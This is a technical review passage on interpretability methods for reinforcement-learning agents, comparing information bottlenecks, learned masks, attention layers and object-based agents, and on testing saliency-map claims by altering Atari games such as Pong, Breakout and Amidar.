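The attention agent of Mott and colleagues passes only 736 numbers from each new frame to its controller, but every pixel on the screen can still influence those numbers. Other researchers have tried to restrict what the agent sees by discarding most of the screen, darkening it with a learned mask or adding noise to it. The resulting pictures look much alike, with a few bright regions on a dark background, but the dark regions mean different things. We can be certain that the agent doesn't use a region only if nothing drawn there could change its outputs, and few of these designs guarantee that.

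### Passing on only the positions of ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built AttentionAgent, whose controller never receives any part of the picture. It receives only the positions of the ten patches that rank highest:

1. Shrink the image to 96 × 96 pixels in colour and cut it into patches of 7 × 7 pixels, spaced 4 pixels apart. This gives a 23 × 23 grid of 529 overlapping patches.
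2. Turn the 147 colour values of each patch into a key and a query of four numbers each.
3. Compare every key with every query and apply a softmax, so that each patch divides one vote among all 529.
4. Add up the votes that each patch receives and keep the ten patches with the most.
5. Give the coordinates of their centres to an LSTM with 16 units, which chooses the action.

There are about 2⁹⁰ ordered lists of ten patches, so the controller can receive at most about 90 bits per frame, whatever the network has learned. The shrunken image takes up 221,184 bits.

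The dark patches can still matter, though, because all 529 patches are scored and each affects the others' scores. A change in a dark patch can push another patch into the top ten or alter the order. The design guarantees that a change has no effect if the same ten patches stay in the same order.

Sorting patches gives no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm that tests 256 sets of weights at a time. This was practical because the agent has only 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for the baseline PPO agent.

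The researchers trained the agents on the original version of CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, and then changed the scenery. An average score of 900 counts as solving the game.

| Version of CarRacing | AttentionAgent | PPO | World-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| Different road and grass colours | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
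| Red blob beside the road | 898 | 855 | 446 |

In DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs, AttentionAgent averaged 1,125, above the 750 needed to solve the task. It scored between 934 and 1,120 after changes to the walls, floor or on-screen text, while the world-model agent fell from 959 to below 250 each time.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suited their method because they did not alter the important objects. But when they drew a second road beside the real one, the agent crossed over to it and drove there. When they replaced the grass with a video, the car stopped and the patches moved to a cat in the video.

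The most instructive failure came with a background of random noise. The original agent scored −58 on it. Agents trained from scratch with the noise averaged 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty, even though they placed every patch on the noise and none on the road. The controller may have inferred the road's position from the gaps between patches. If so, the highlighted patches would leave out the road even though the controller relied on it. Something similar may happen in DoomTakeCover, where some patches sat on the portrait in the status panel. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances.

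They didn't test the design on Atari games, some of which would probably expose its weakness. In Ms. Pacman, a ghost that has turned blue can be in the same place as a dangerous one. The controller could tell them apart only if the change of colour also changed the ranking.

### Masks for an agent that already exists

AttentionAgent has to learn the game from scratch. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Shi, Huang and colleagues instead froze a trained agent and trained a second network to hide as much of the frame as possible without changing the agent's actions. They tested this on Atari games and on Duckietown, a driving simulator.

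The second network reuses the agent's own convolutional layers and adds a decoder, which outputs a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the frame by the mask turns the hidden pixels black. The decoder learns from 50,000 recorded frames by minimising

$$L=\tfrac12\lVert \pi(m\odot s)-\pi(s)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises changes to the agent's policy, and the second adds $\alpha$ for every fully visible pixel. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and that hiding a 25-pixel object would change the policy from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.60, 0.28, 0.12). Hiding it would lower the second term by 0.0025 but raise the first by 0.0037, so the object stays visible. If $\alpha$ were twice as large, the second term would fall by 0.0050 and the object would be hidden. Whether something appears in the mask therefore depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the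 agent. Shi and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually to see what stayed visible longest. In Duckietown, nearby lane markings stayed visible longer than distant ones.

Black objects are a problem for the mask, as they are for the black fills described earlier. In Tennis, an important object was already black, so masking it made no difference. Shi and colleagues therefore had to brighten every pixel slightly before applying the method.

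The agent can't read a pixel where the mask is exactly zero. But the decoder ends in a sigmoid function, which never quite reaches zero, and a mask value of 0.02 still leaves a white pixel with a brightness of about 5 out of 255. The mask itself can also carry information, because the network that produces it receives the whole frame. It could reveal a patch of wall whenever an enemy appears in a hidden corner. An investigator can test for this by changing the hidden corner, recomputing the mask and checking whether the visible area changes.

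Even a perfect mask describes the masked agent, which can behave differently from the original. In Duckietown, the masked agent earned more reward than the original on nine of ten maps, most of which were new to both. Unfamiliar scenery probably disturbed the original agent, and the mask removed some of it, so on those maps the mask may hide part of what drives the original agent's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also trained new agents on only the pixels inside the masks, and compared them with agents trained on pixels chosen by the blur method or by gradients. In Enduro, the average score was 2,755 with the learned masks, 1,741 with the blur method and 820 with gradients. The ranking was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. The learned masks thus kept more of the information an agent needs than the other two methods did. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on full frames,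 so it doesn't show how much of that information the masks lost.

### Attention layers that hide nothing

A popular alternative is to add a small attention layer to an ordinary agent and train the two together. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, did this with Rainbow, the improved version of DQN. In their *region-sensitive Rainbow*, the convolutional layers produce 64 numbers for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. The added layer computes two maps of weights, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and uses them to rescale the grid $I$:

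$$F=P_1\odot I+P_2\odot I.$$

All 3,136 numbers still reach the rest of the network, and no weight is exactly zero, so the design doesn't guarantee that any part of the frame goes unused.

To visualize each map, Yang and colleagues take its highest-scoring cell and show every pixel for which the gradient of the cell's score is non-zero. They call this region a "gaze". A cell's score can depend on 36 × 36 pixels, so one gaze can cover 18% of the frame.

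In Enduro, one gaze followed the player's car and the other usually followed the cars ahead. When the agent had only 13 cars left to pass that day, the second gaze moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Once the agent had met the target, both gazes rested on the flags that mark success, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the next day it accelerated again, with one gaze on the mountains and the sky. Yang and colleagues concluded that the agent recognised dawn and expected rewards to resume. This suggests that Greydanus and colleagues' agent may have been using the mountains to tell the time, although they had treated the bright mountains in their Enduro maps as a distraction. Painting dawn colours on the mountains too early would test this, since an agent that relies on them should then accelerate too early.

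The apparent difference in role between the two gazes is less certain. The formula is equivalent to $F=(P_1+P_2)\odot I$, so the agent's actions depend only on the sum of the maps. Replacing both maps with their average would make the two gazes coincide without changing how the agent plays.

Yang and colleagues report that their agent outscored their own re-run of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied it in Pong. The largest relative gain was in Space Invaders, from 3,001 to 19,670, but Rainbow's published score in that game is 18,789, so most of the gain may come from a poor re-run. For each game, they also chose between two ways of normalising the weights.

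The advantage didn't carry over to another algorithm. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained the same layer with PPO, using five agents per game. Agents with the layer averaged 583 in BeamRider, compared with 6,949 for the plain network. They roughly matched the plain network in Breakout and Enduro, and scored lower in the other three games.

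Nikulin and colleagues designed an attention layer whose weights don't have to sum to one. The "sparse" version attaches this layer to the usual convolutional layers. They also tried summing the weighted cells, which reduces 3,136 numbers to 64. The "dense" version uses convolutional layers whose cells each cover a smaller patch of the screen. It gives sharper pictures but fits in memory only with the summing.

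| Game | Plain network | Sparse | Sparse with summing | Dense with summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The sparse layer lowers the score little or not at all, but it also doesn't restrict information. When summing creates a real bottleneck, the same layer scores lower than the plain network in all six games. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that summing discards information about where things are. Mott and colleagues had avoided this by attaching position numbers to each cell, which Nikulin and colleagues didn't try.

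The maps spread each cell's weight over the whole patch of screen that feeds into the cell, instead of over one small square. This method is worth copying because it doesn't imply more precision than the network has, though it makes the sparse agent's maps look coarse. The dense agent's maps brightened around the oxygen meter in Seaquest as oxygen ran low, just before the submarine surfaced.

Pham and Cangelosi's extractor, which uses non-overlapping filters, also passes on the whole weighted grid. Over 57 games, its median score was 157% of the human level, compared with 140% for the same agent without it and 146% for an attention layer on ordinary overlapping filters. (The paper labels these as means, but the headings are probably swapped, because a few enormous scores usually pull the Atari mean far above the median.) The mean was 944%, between the other two agents' 922% and 955%, so the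 extractor doesn't seem to lower scores much. In Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, some agents learned to do nothing, and Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training.

### Counting information in bits

Adding noise to the values that pass through a network limits the information they carry, because nearby values become hard to tell apart. Reducing the number of values doesn't limit the information much by itself, since one precise number can encode a great deal.

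*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input $X$ and a signal $Z$ computed from it,

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr)\bigr],$$

which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the signals that a particular input produces and the signals that occur overall. Suppose a Pong ball is equally likely to be rising or falling. A signal that always gives the right direction carries 1 bit about it, one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right half the time carries none.

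The *information bottleneck* looks for a signal that reveals as much as possible about a target $Y$ and as little as possible about the input:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X).$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of each unit of information. For an agent, expected reward can replace the first term.

The difficulty is computing $p(z)$, which would require averaging over every possible input. The usual solution is to put a simple distribution $q(z)$, such as the standard normal, in its place. This gives

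$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\Vert q(z))\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}(p(z)\Vert q(z))\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\Vert q(z))\bigr],$$

because a divergence is never negative. A poor choice of $q$ makes the estimate too high but never too low.

If a frame produces a signal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the formula from the variational autoencoder gives its divergence from the standard normal:

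$$\tfrac12\bigl(2^2+0.5^2-1-\ln 0.5^2\bigr)=2.32\text{ nats}.$$

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this value to 3.34 bits. The bound applies to the average over all frames, so 3.34 bits is one frame's contribution to that average, not a limit for that frame alone.

### Adding noise to a trained network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this bound to explain image classifiers that had already finished training. They choose a layer inside the network and replace each activation $R$ with a mixture of itself and noise:

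$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same mean and standard deviation as that activation across many images. The activation passes unchanged when $\lambda=1$ and is replaced entirely by noise when $\lambda=0$. If an activation is four standard deviations above its average and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the mixture has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in standardised units. This is the signal in the example above, so it counts as 3.34 bits of information.

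For each image, the method starts with almost no noise and adjusts $\lambda$ at every location to minimise the classification error plus $\beta$ times the information penalty. This takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each, or 100 runs of the network. Adding up the penalty at each location gives a heatmap in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

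Schulz and colleagues say that the network doesn't need regions with a score of zero for its prediction, but that it may still use them when there is no noise. If two regions contain the same evidence, like the bricks and the score digits in Breakout, the method may give one of them zero bits even if the unaltered agent relies on it.

The guarantee also applies to cells in an internal layer, and the patches of neighbouring cells may share pixels. To rule out an object on the screen, an investigator therefore has to check every cell whose patch includes it.

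In tests on two classifiers, the method beat all ten alternatives in five of six comparisons. Some comparisons measured how well the maps covered the labelled object, which is weak evidence of fidelity. In others, Schulz and colleagues removed image tiles in order of their scores, but they had also used that test to choose the method's settings. The maps did change considerably when they randomised the last layer.

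These experiments used photographs, not Atari agents. Applying the method to an agent would require adding a penalty for any departure from the agent's original policy. After the optimisation, the classifiers usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which suggests that the noise had removed the evidence against it. Without the penalty, if an agent chose "up" with a probability of only 0.55, the map would explain a much more confident decision.

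### Charging for information about the goal

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, put a price on one particular input. Their agents receive a goal at the start of each episode, such as the location of a reward, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\, I(A;G\mid S),$$

where the second term is the information that the action $A$ reveals about the goal $G$ in a given state $S$. The agent therefore learns habits that work for any goal and departs from them only when the extra reward is worth the price.

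In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at the end of each arm, the agent walks up the stem regardless of where the goal is, so its actions there reveal nothing about the goal's location. At the junction, it has to turn left for one goal and right for the other, so its choice reveals 1 bit if both goals are equally likely. Goyal and colleagues call places like this junction *decision states*.

In practice, an encoder turns the state and the goal into a noisy signal, and the rest of the agent receives the goal only through that signal. The action can't reveal more about the goal than the signal contains, so the divergence bound applies here too. Plotting the divergence at each step shows when the agent receives information about the goal. Where the divergence is zero for every goal, the goal cannot affect the action. The method doesn't restrict the agent's view of the maze, so it doesn't show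 which parts of the picture matter.

The penalty helped the agents find an object in new mazes. After training in mazes with small rooms, they found it in two sets of mazes with larger rooms 81% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% and 36% for ordinary A2C agents. Agents with the same architecture as the penalized agents, but trained without the penalty, found it only 44% and 24% of the time, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the architecture.

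The main experiments use grid mazes, including a simplified Pac-Man maze with a goal square. An ordinary Atari game has the same goal throughout, so there is no goal information to penalize. The penalty could instead apply to information the agent takes from the current frame. Its size at each step would then indicate when the agent needs to look at the screen and when its memory is enough.

### Bottlenecks made of named objects

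With all the pictures so far, a person must decide what a bright region contains and how the agent uses it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes SCoBots, agents that work with named objects at every stage. One component finds the objects in the last few frames and lists their properties, such as position. Another computes relations between the objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. A readable model, for example a decision tree, then uses these relations to choose the action.

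A rule for Pong might be "if the ball is more than four pixels above the paddle, move up". One for Ms. Pacman could be "move away from a nearby ghost unless it is blue", which would show whether the agent is chasing the ghost or fleeing from it.

The components can be trained separately. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) combines a rule-based policy with an object finder that learns without labels, and tests the result on Atari games.

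*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) takes a less drastic approach called OCCAM. A detector finds the moving objects, and a mask removes everything else before the frame reaches an ordinary network. Some versions of the mask also use the type of object, and one replaces the picture with a list of properties. In the other versions, the investigator can see what the agent may use but has no rule that explains its actions.

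Both approaches guarantee that anything the detector leaves out can affect the agent only by changing what the detector finds. This becomes a problem when the list of objects is incomplete. If a Seaquest agent's list had no oxygen meter, the agent would have to guess when to surface. A detector that finds only moving objects could miss the walls of a maze. If the Enduro agent of Yang and colleagues did use the mountains to recognise dawn, an agent restricted to cars could not have learned to do so, and nobody studying it would have learned that the mountains were useful.

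Objects on the list can also lose detail. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that 64 × 64 masks lose important details, and that the memory and computation they need grow quadratically with resolution.

A complete list of objects still doesn't ensure that the agent uses them as intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested several kinds of object-based PPO agents on altered Atari games. Using objects helped mainly when the alteration was visual. When it changed how the game worked, some agents still relied on shortcuts. For example, a Pong agent could follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, even with both on its list. Readable rules would make this easy to spot, but a mask showing both objects would look sensible.

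### Choosing between the designs

The table runs roughly from the firmest limit to the loosest.

| Design | What is certain to go unused | Training needed | Effect on score | What the picture shows | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects or object masks | Anything the detector omits, unless it affects the detection | New agent | Can fall if the list is incomplete | The objects available, and with SCoBots the rules | Atari |
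| AttentionAgent | Everything except the order and positions of the top ten patches | New agent | No loss in two games | The ten patches | CarRacing, DoomTakeCover |
| Noise in a trained network | Cells with zero bits, but only while the noise is present | None | Original unchanged | Bits at each location | Image classifiers |
| InfoBot | The goal, wherever its cost is zero | New agent | Higher success in new mazes | When the goal matters | Grid mazes |
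| Masks of Shi and colleagues | Pixels masked to exactly zero, unless they affect the mask | Mask decoder only | Often higher with the mask on | Pixels that are enough to reproduce the action | Atari, Duckietown |
| Attention with summing, from Nikulin and colleagues | No particular region, though only 64 numbers pass | New agent | Lower in all six games | Where the weights are high | Atari |
| Attention that only rescales | Nothing | New agent | Usually small, with a large loss in BeamRider under PPO | Where the weights are high | Atari |

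For an agent already in use, the realistic options are a learned mask or added noise, because the other methods require replacing the agent. A new agent can be built with a stricter limit on the information it uses. Named objects are the most readable option if the game has few kinds of object and the detector finds them all.

Whichever design produced the picture, an investigator can test a dark region by replacing it with the same region from another recorded frame. The investigator then runs the whole system again, including any step that selects patches or draws a mask, and compares the logits. If the logits change, the agent's decision still depends on something in that region. For a learned mask or added noise, repeating the test on the original agent shows whether the explanation holds for it too.

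## Testing a claim about the agent by changing the game

A saliency map, generated frame or attention map usually fits several explanations of an agent's behavior. To choose between them, an investigator has to find a situation where they predict different behavior. One option is to train an agent whose habits are known in advance. Another is to change the game and see whether the agent behaves as the explanation predicts.

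### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained some agents to have a bad habit. At the top of every frame they added "hint pixels" that encoded the most probable action of a strong expert agent. New agents then learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames, which they could do by reading the hint pixels. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to predict the policy from the game itself.

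Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly in all three games.

The controls matter because their frames also had hint pixels at the top. A method that highlights anything bright would have highlighted those pixels for both groups. The experiment therefore shows that a blur map can find a cue a network depends on and leave out a similar one the network ignores.

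This test was easy, though, because the hints were separate from the game's objects and contained the whole answer. In an ordinary Atari frame, the useful information is spread over several objects, which often give the same information. Even in this easy test, some maps of the hint-reading agents also highlighted the ball.

The experiment also can't support an explanation of how an agent uses a region, such as the account of the Pong kill shot. Scrambling the hints during play would have tested the claim about these agents directly, since the hint-readers' scores should fall sharply while the controls' scores stay the same.

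### How often anyone checks

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers use saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence.

Two of those three claims came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. They put an extra pellet beside a path their Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training, and the agent kept to the path without eating it. They also turned the triangle of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent still shot from the left. Both results are consistent with memorisation. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim, about oxygen in Seaquest, and followed it up by watching the agent play.

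The survey counts claims rather than papers, and 17 of the 46 claims are descriptions of individual pictures by Yang and colleagues. Leaving those out would raise the share of tested claims from 7% to 10%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Some of the claims couldn't have failed any test as they were worded. One example is the Seaquest diver that the network supposedly "misunderstood" as an enemy, since it is unclear what observation would show that a network had *not* misunderstood something. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims:

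> {Concepts} are salient, so the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.

The diver claim might become "the diver is salient, so the agent has learned to treat divers as enemies, resulting in firing whenever a diver is in line with the submarine". This version can be shown false, because an investigator could put divers and enemies at the same positions and compare how often the agent fires.

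### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort the possible changes by what they alter.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | The concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding faint noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

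In the study of causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter. Whether a change counts as fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Moving the player in a maze game doesn't change the displayed score, so it might be acceptable in a test about the score, but it does change the distance to every enemy.

Most saliency methods, including the blur, distort the frame. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let researchers change the games' internal variables. They could move a wall or an enemy and let the game draw the frame as usual. They averaged the saliency over a box around each object of interest.

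They tested three claims this way, making gradient, blur and object maps for each. They used A2C agents with no LSTM, which simplified the edits because the agents had no long-term memory that could conflict with the changed frame.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first claim was that bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if this were true, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways.

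The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still changed. Reflecting the ball, paddle and bricks together didn't produce a reflected saliency map. The saliency therefore depended on where things were on the screen, and not only on whether there was a tunnel or where it was relative to the ball.

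This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but the agent may still have been aiming at the original one. An agent whose tunnels nearly always appeared on one side during training could have learned to aim only there. The experiment also didn't measure whether the agent hits the ball towards the tunnel, which is part of the claim. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the move would test that part directly.

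### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues wondered whether the agent was using the score to guide where it should be on the board. The game is deterministic, so a memorised route would produce the same scores at the same places every time.

They altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency on the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The table shows the correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in saliency.

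| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The main text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the appendix only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The p-values don't mean much, because successive moments of a game aren't independent. The sizes of the correlations are more informative. Even a correlation of 0.274 means that one difference accounts for only 7.5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the analysis, which set the saliency to zero after the agent died and kept the reward at its last value.

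Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, but their result also partly supports the maps. The maps showed the score as important, and changing the score did affect how the agent played. There is also no reason to expect the saliency to change much when the score does, because an object map measures the effect of hiding the digits, and an agent that relies on them may be affected equally whether they read 50 or 150.

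It is unclear how the agent uses the score. It may use it to find its place on a memorised route, or unfamiliar digits may just disrupt its play. To tell these apart, one could restore a saved game, display the score from an earlier point on the route, and see whether the agent makes the move it normally makes at that point.

### Moving enemies in Amidar

The third claim was that enemies are salient because the agent has learned to identify those close to it, and so avoids collisions. Nearby enemies had looked brighter to people watching the videos. Atrey and colleagues first checked this impression by recording each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames without changing the game. They then moved the salient enemies closer to the player or further away.

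With object maps, they found no consistent relationship. The correlation for the five enemies ranged from about −0.28 to 0.12 in normal play, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when they moved the enemies themselves. (The paper lists −0.298 for one enemy in normal play, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298.)

The blur-map results are more mixed than the main text suggests. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. This may be partly because a blur centred on a nearby enemy also blurs the player. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship remained for only one of the five, with a correlation of −0.13. For the gradient maps, the appendix lists the slope, correlation and p-value as exactly zero for every enemy they moved. A correlation of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so these entries probably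 reflect a failed measurement.

The impression that close enemies are brighter was therefore mostly wrong, at least for object maps. The agent may still avoid enemies. It could respond to any enemy in the same corridor, at any distance, or only to those heading towards it.

### Maps and stories

The mistake in these cases was to infer from a bright region that the agent had learned a particular concept. None of them shows that a map was wrong about the quantity it measures. Other tests, such as randomising the layers, address the separate question of whether a map reflects the trained network at all. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore and not to explain, which seems right when there is no further test.

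Their own test, however, relies on the strong assumption that a concept's saliency stays the same wherever the concept appears, because the agent's representation of it is fixed. But an agent could recognise every tunnel and still be more sensitive to one that the ball is about to enter. A change in saliency is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than behaviour that differs from what the claim predicts.

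They also warn that repeated edits would work badly with recurrent agents, which remember what came before. If an enemy jumps across the maze at every step, the agent's memory will no longer match the game. Restoring both the game and the memory from a saved point before each edit would keep these mismatches from accumulating.

### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues tried to make saliency maps better evidence. They calculated a number for each object instead of interpreting individual pictures, tracked these numbers through training, compared them between groups of agents, and checked the differences against behaviour. They also repeated the measurements with other saliency methods.

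Their *attention profile* adds up the saliency on the pixels of each object and averages over a set of frames:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{p\in P_o(x)} S_p(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of frames, $P_o(x)$ is the set of pixels that object $o$ covers in frame $x$, and $S_p(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$. If the totals in Breakout are 12 for the bricks, 6 for the ball and 2 for the paddle, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. "Attention" again means only saliency.

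For their main results, Beylier and colleagues apply layer-wise relevance propagation to the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance. They weight each neuron's map by its relevance.

An object's share also depends on its appearance. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong, the ball's share rose even in untrained networks. The bricks cover far more of the screen than the ball, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean they are more important. Comparing the same object between agents on the same frames is therefore safer than comparing two objects.

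### Recolouring the bricks

At the end of training in Breakout, DQN agents had a much larger share of saliency on the bricks than A2C and PPO agents, about 60% compared with 20%. The same was true of QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. If the shares reflect what the agents rely on, changing the look of the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN agents much more than A2C and PPO agents.

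Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}},$$

so that a fall from 400 to 20 would give −0.95. During training, the value approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which means that the agents almost stopped scoring. It stayed near zero for A2C and PPO. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four.

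The test addresses several alternative explanations. A2C and PPO agents kept playing well, so the new colours hadn't made the game unplayable. The control shows that the other agents didn't fail with every change of colour. On the normal game, DQN scored only about 200, but QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO. Weak play therefore doesn't explain QR-DQN's collapse, and the normal scores couldn't have predicted the difference between QR-DQN and PPO.

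Another experiment changed how much the agents relied on the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moments of play that they reuse many times. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this gives extra weight to rare brick patterns, so they trained agents with buffers of between 100 and 1,000,000 moments. With larger buffers, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, while scoring about the same in the normal game. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there. Each setting had only three agents, but the evidence is stronger than a comparison of algorithms, because algorithms also differ in their other training settings.

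The results don't show how the agents use the bricks. The saliency comes from a layer that A2C and PPO use for both the policy and the state value, so a 20% share of saliency could mean that the bricks mainly affect the value. Recolouring tests only whether appearance matters. An agent that relied on the positions of the gaps might cope with new colours but fail if the gaps were in different places.

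The other three saliency methods, including the blur, also showed that DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks. But SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the frame, gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did. Someone using only SmoothGrad might have expected those agents to fail with recoloured bricks too. The behavioural test shows which method to trust here.

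Beylier and colleagues also compared the full profiles of the four algorithms in Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. Their statistic, which is 0 when groups overlap completely and 1 when they separate completely, was between 0.80 and 0.93 in every game. Agents trained with the same algorithm thus tend to rely on similar objects, so a result from one DQN agent is probably some evidence about others with the same settings.

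### Pong with two balls

Unlike the replay-buffer experiment, which changed how the agents learned, another experiment changed their task. Beylier and colleagues wrote a version of Pong with two balls of different colours. In the *distractor* version, only the first ball affected the reward. In the *dual* version, the first ball worked as usual, and the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed.

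They trained 50 agents on each version. Distractor agents had more saliency on the first ball, and dual agents had more on the second. Then 20 agents from each version played 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. They mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the pattern. The three other saliency methods showed the same preference in each group, though less sharply.

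The agreement is reassuring but not very surprising, because one could predict from the reward alone which ball an agent should chase. A stricter test would be to compare agents trained on the same version and check whether those with more saliency on the second ball also choose it more often.

The distractor agents still had some saliency on the second ball, and in the trials they sometimes moved the paddle to hit it, although doing so never earned them anything. The saliency map alone would also have been consistent with agents that checked the second ball only in order to ignore it.

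Attention profiles are also limited, because someone has to list the objects in advance and the profile can't show whether the agent uses an object's position, its speed or its distance to something else. Saliency would appear on both the ball and the paddle whether the agent used only the gap between them or each position separately.

### Atari games with edited memory

Toybox covers only the games that somebody has rewritten. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the original games by overwriting bytes in the console's memory while a game runs. Its first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 of over 33.

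An edit to the game's memory can fail without warning. In Pong, two memory cells contain the height of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no lasting effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. Checking both the picture and the memory one step after each edit can reveal such failures.

Pong also provides the clearest case of a misleading map. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows a PPO agent whose map highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent failed to catch the ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, and the agent had learned to use the opponent's height as a guide to the ball's height.

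Hiding the opponent produces frames that the agent has never seen, so it might have failed only because they were unfamiliar. A second variation mostly avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it from when it hits the ball until the agent returns the ball. Each object looks normal, but the opponent's vertical position no longer follows the ball as the ball approaches the agent.

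Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on this and other variations. They also trained new agents on each variation and tested people who had practised on the original game. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on the change | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
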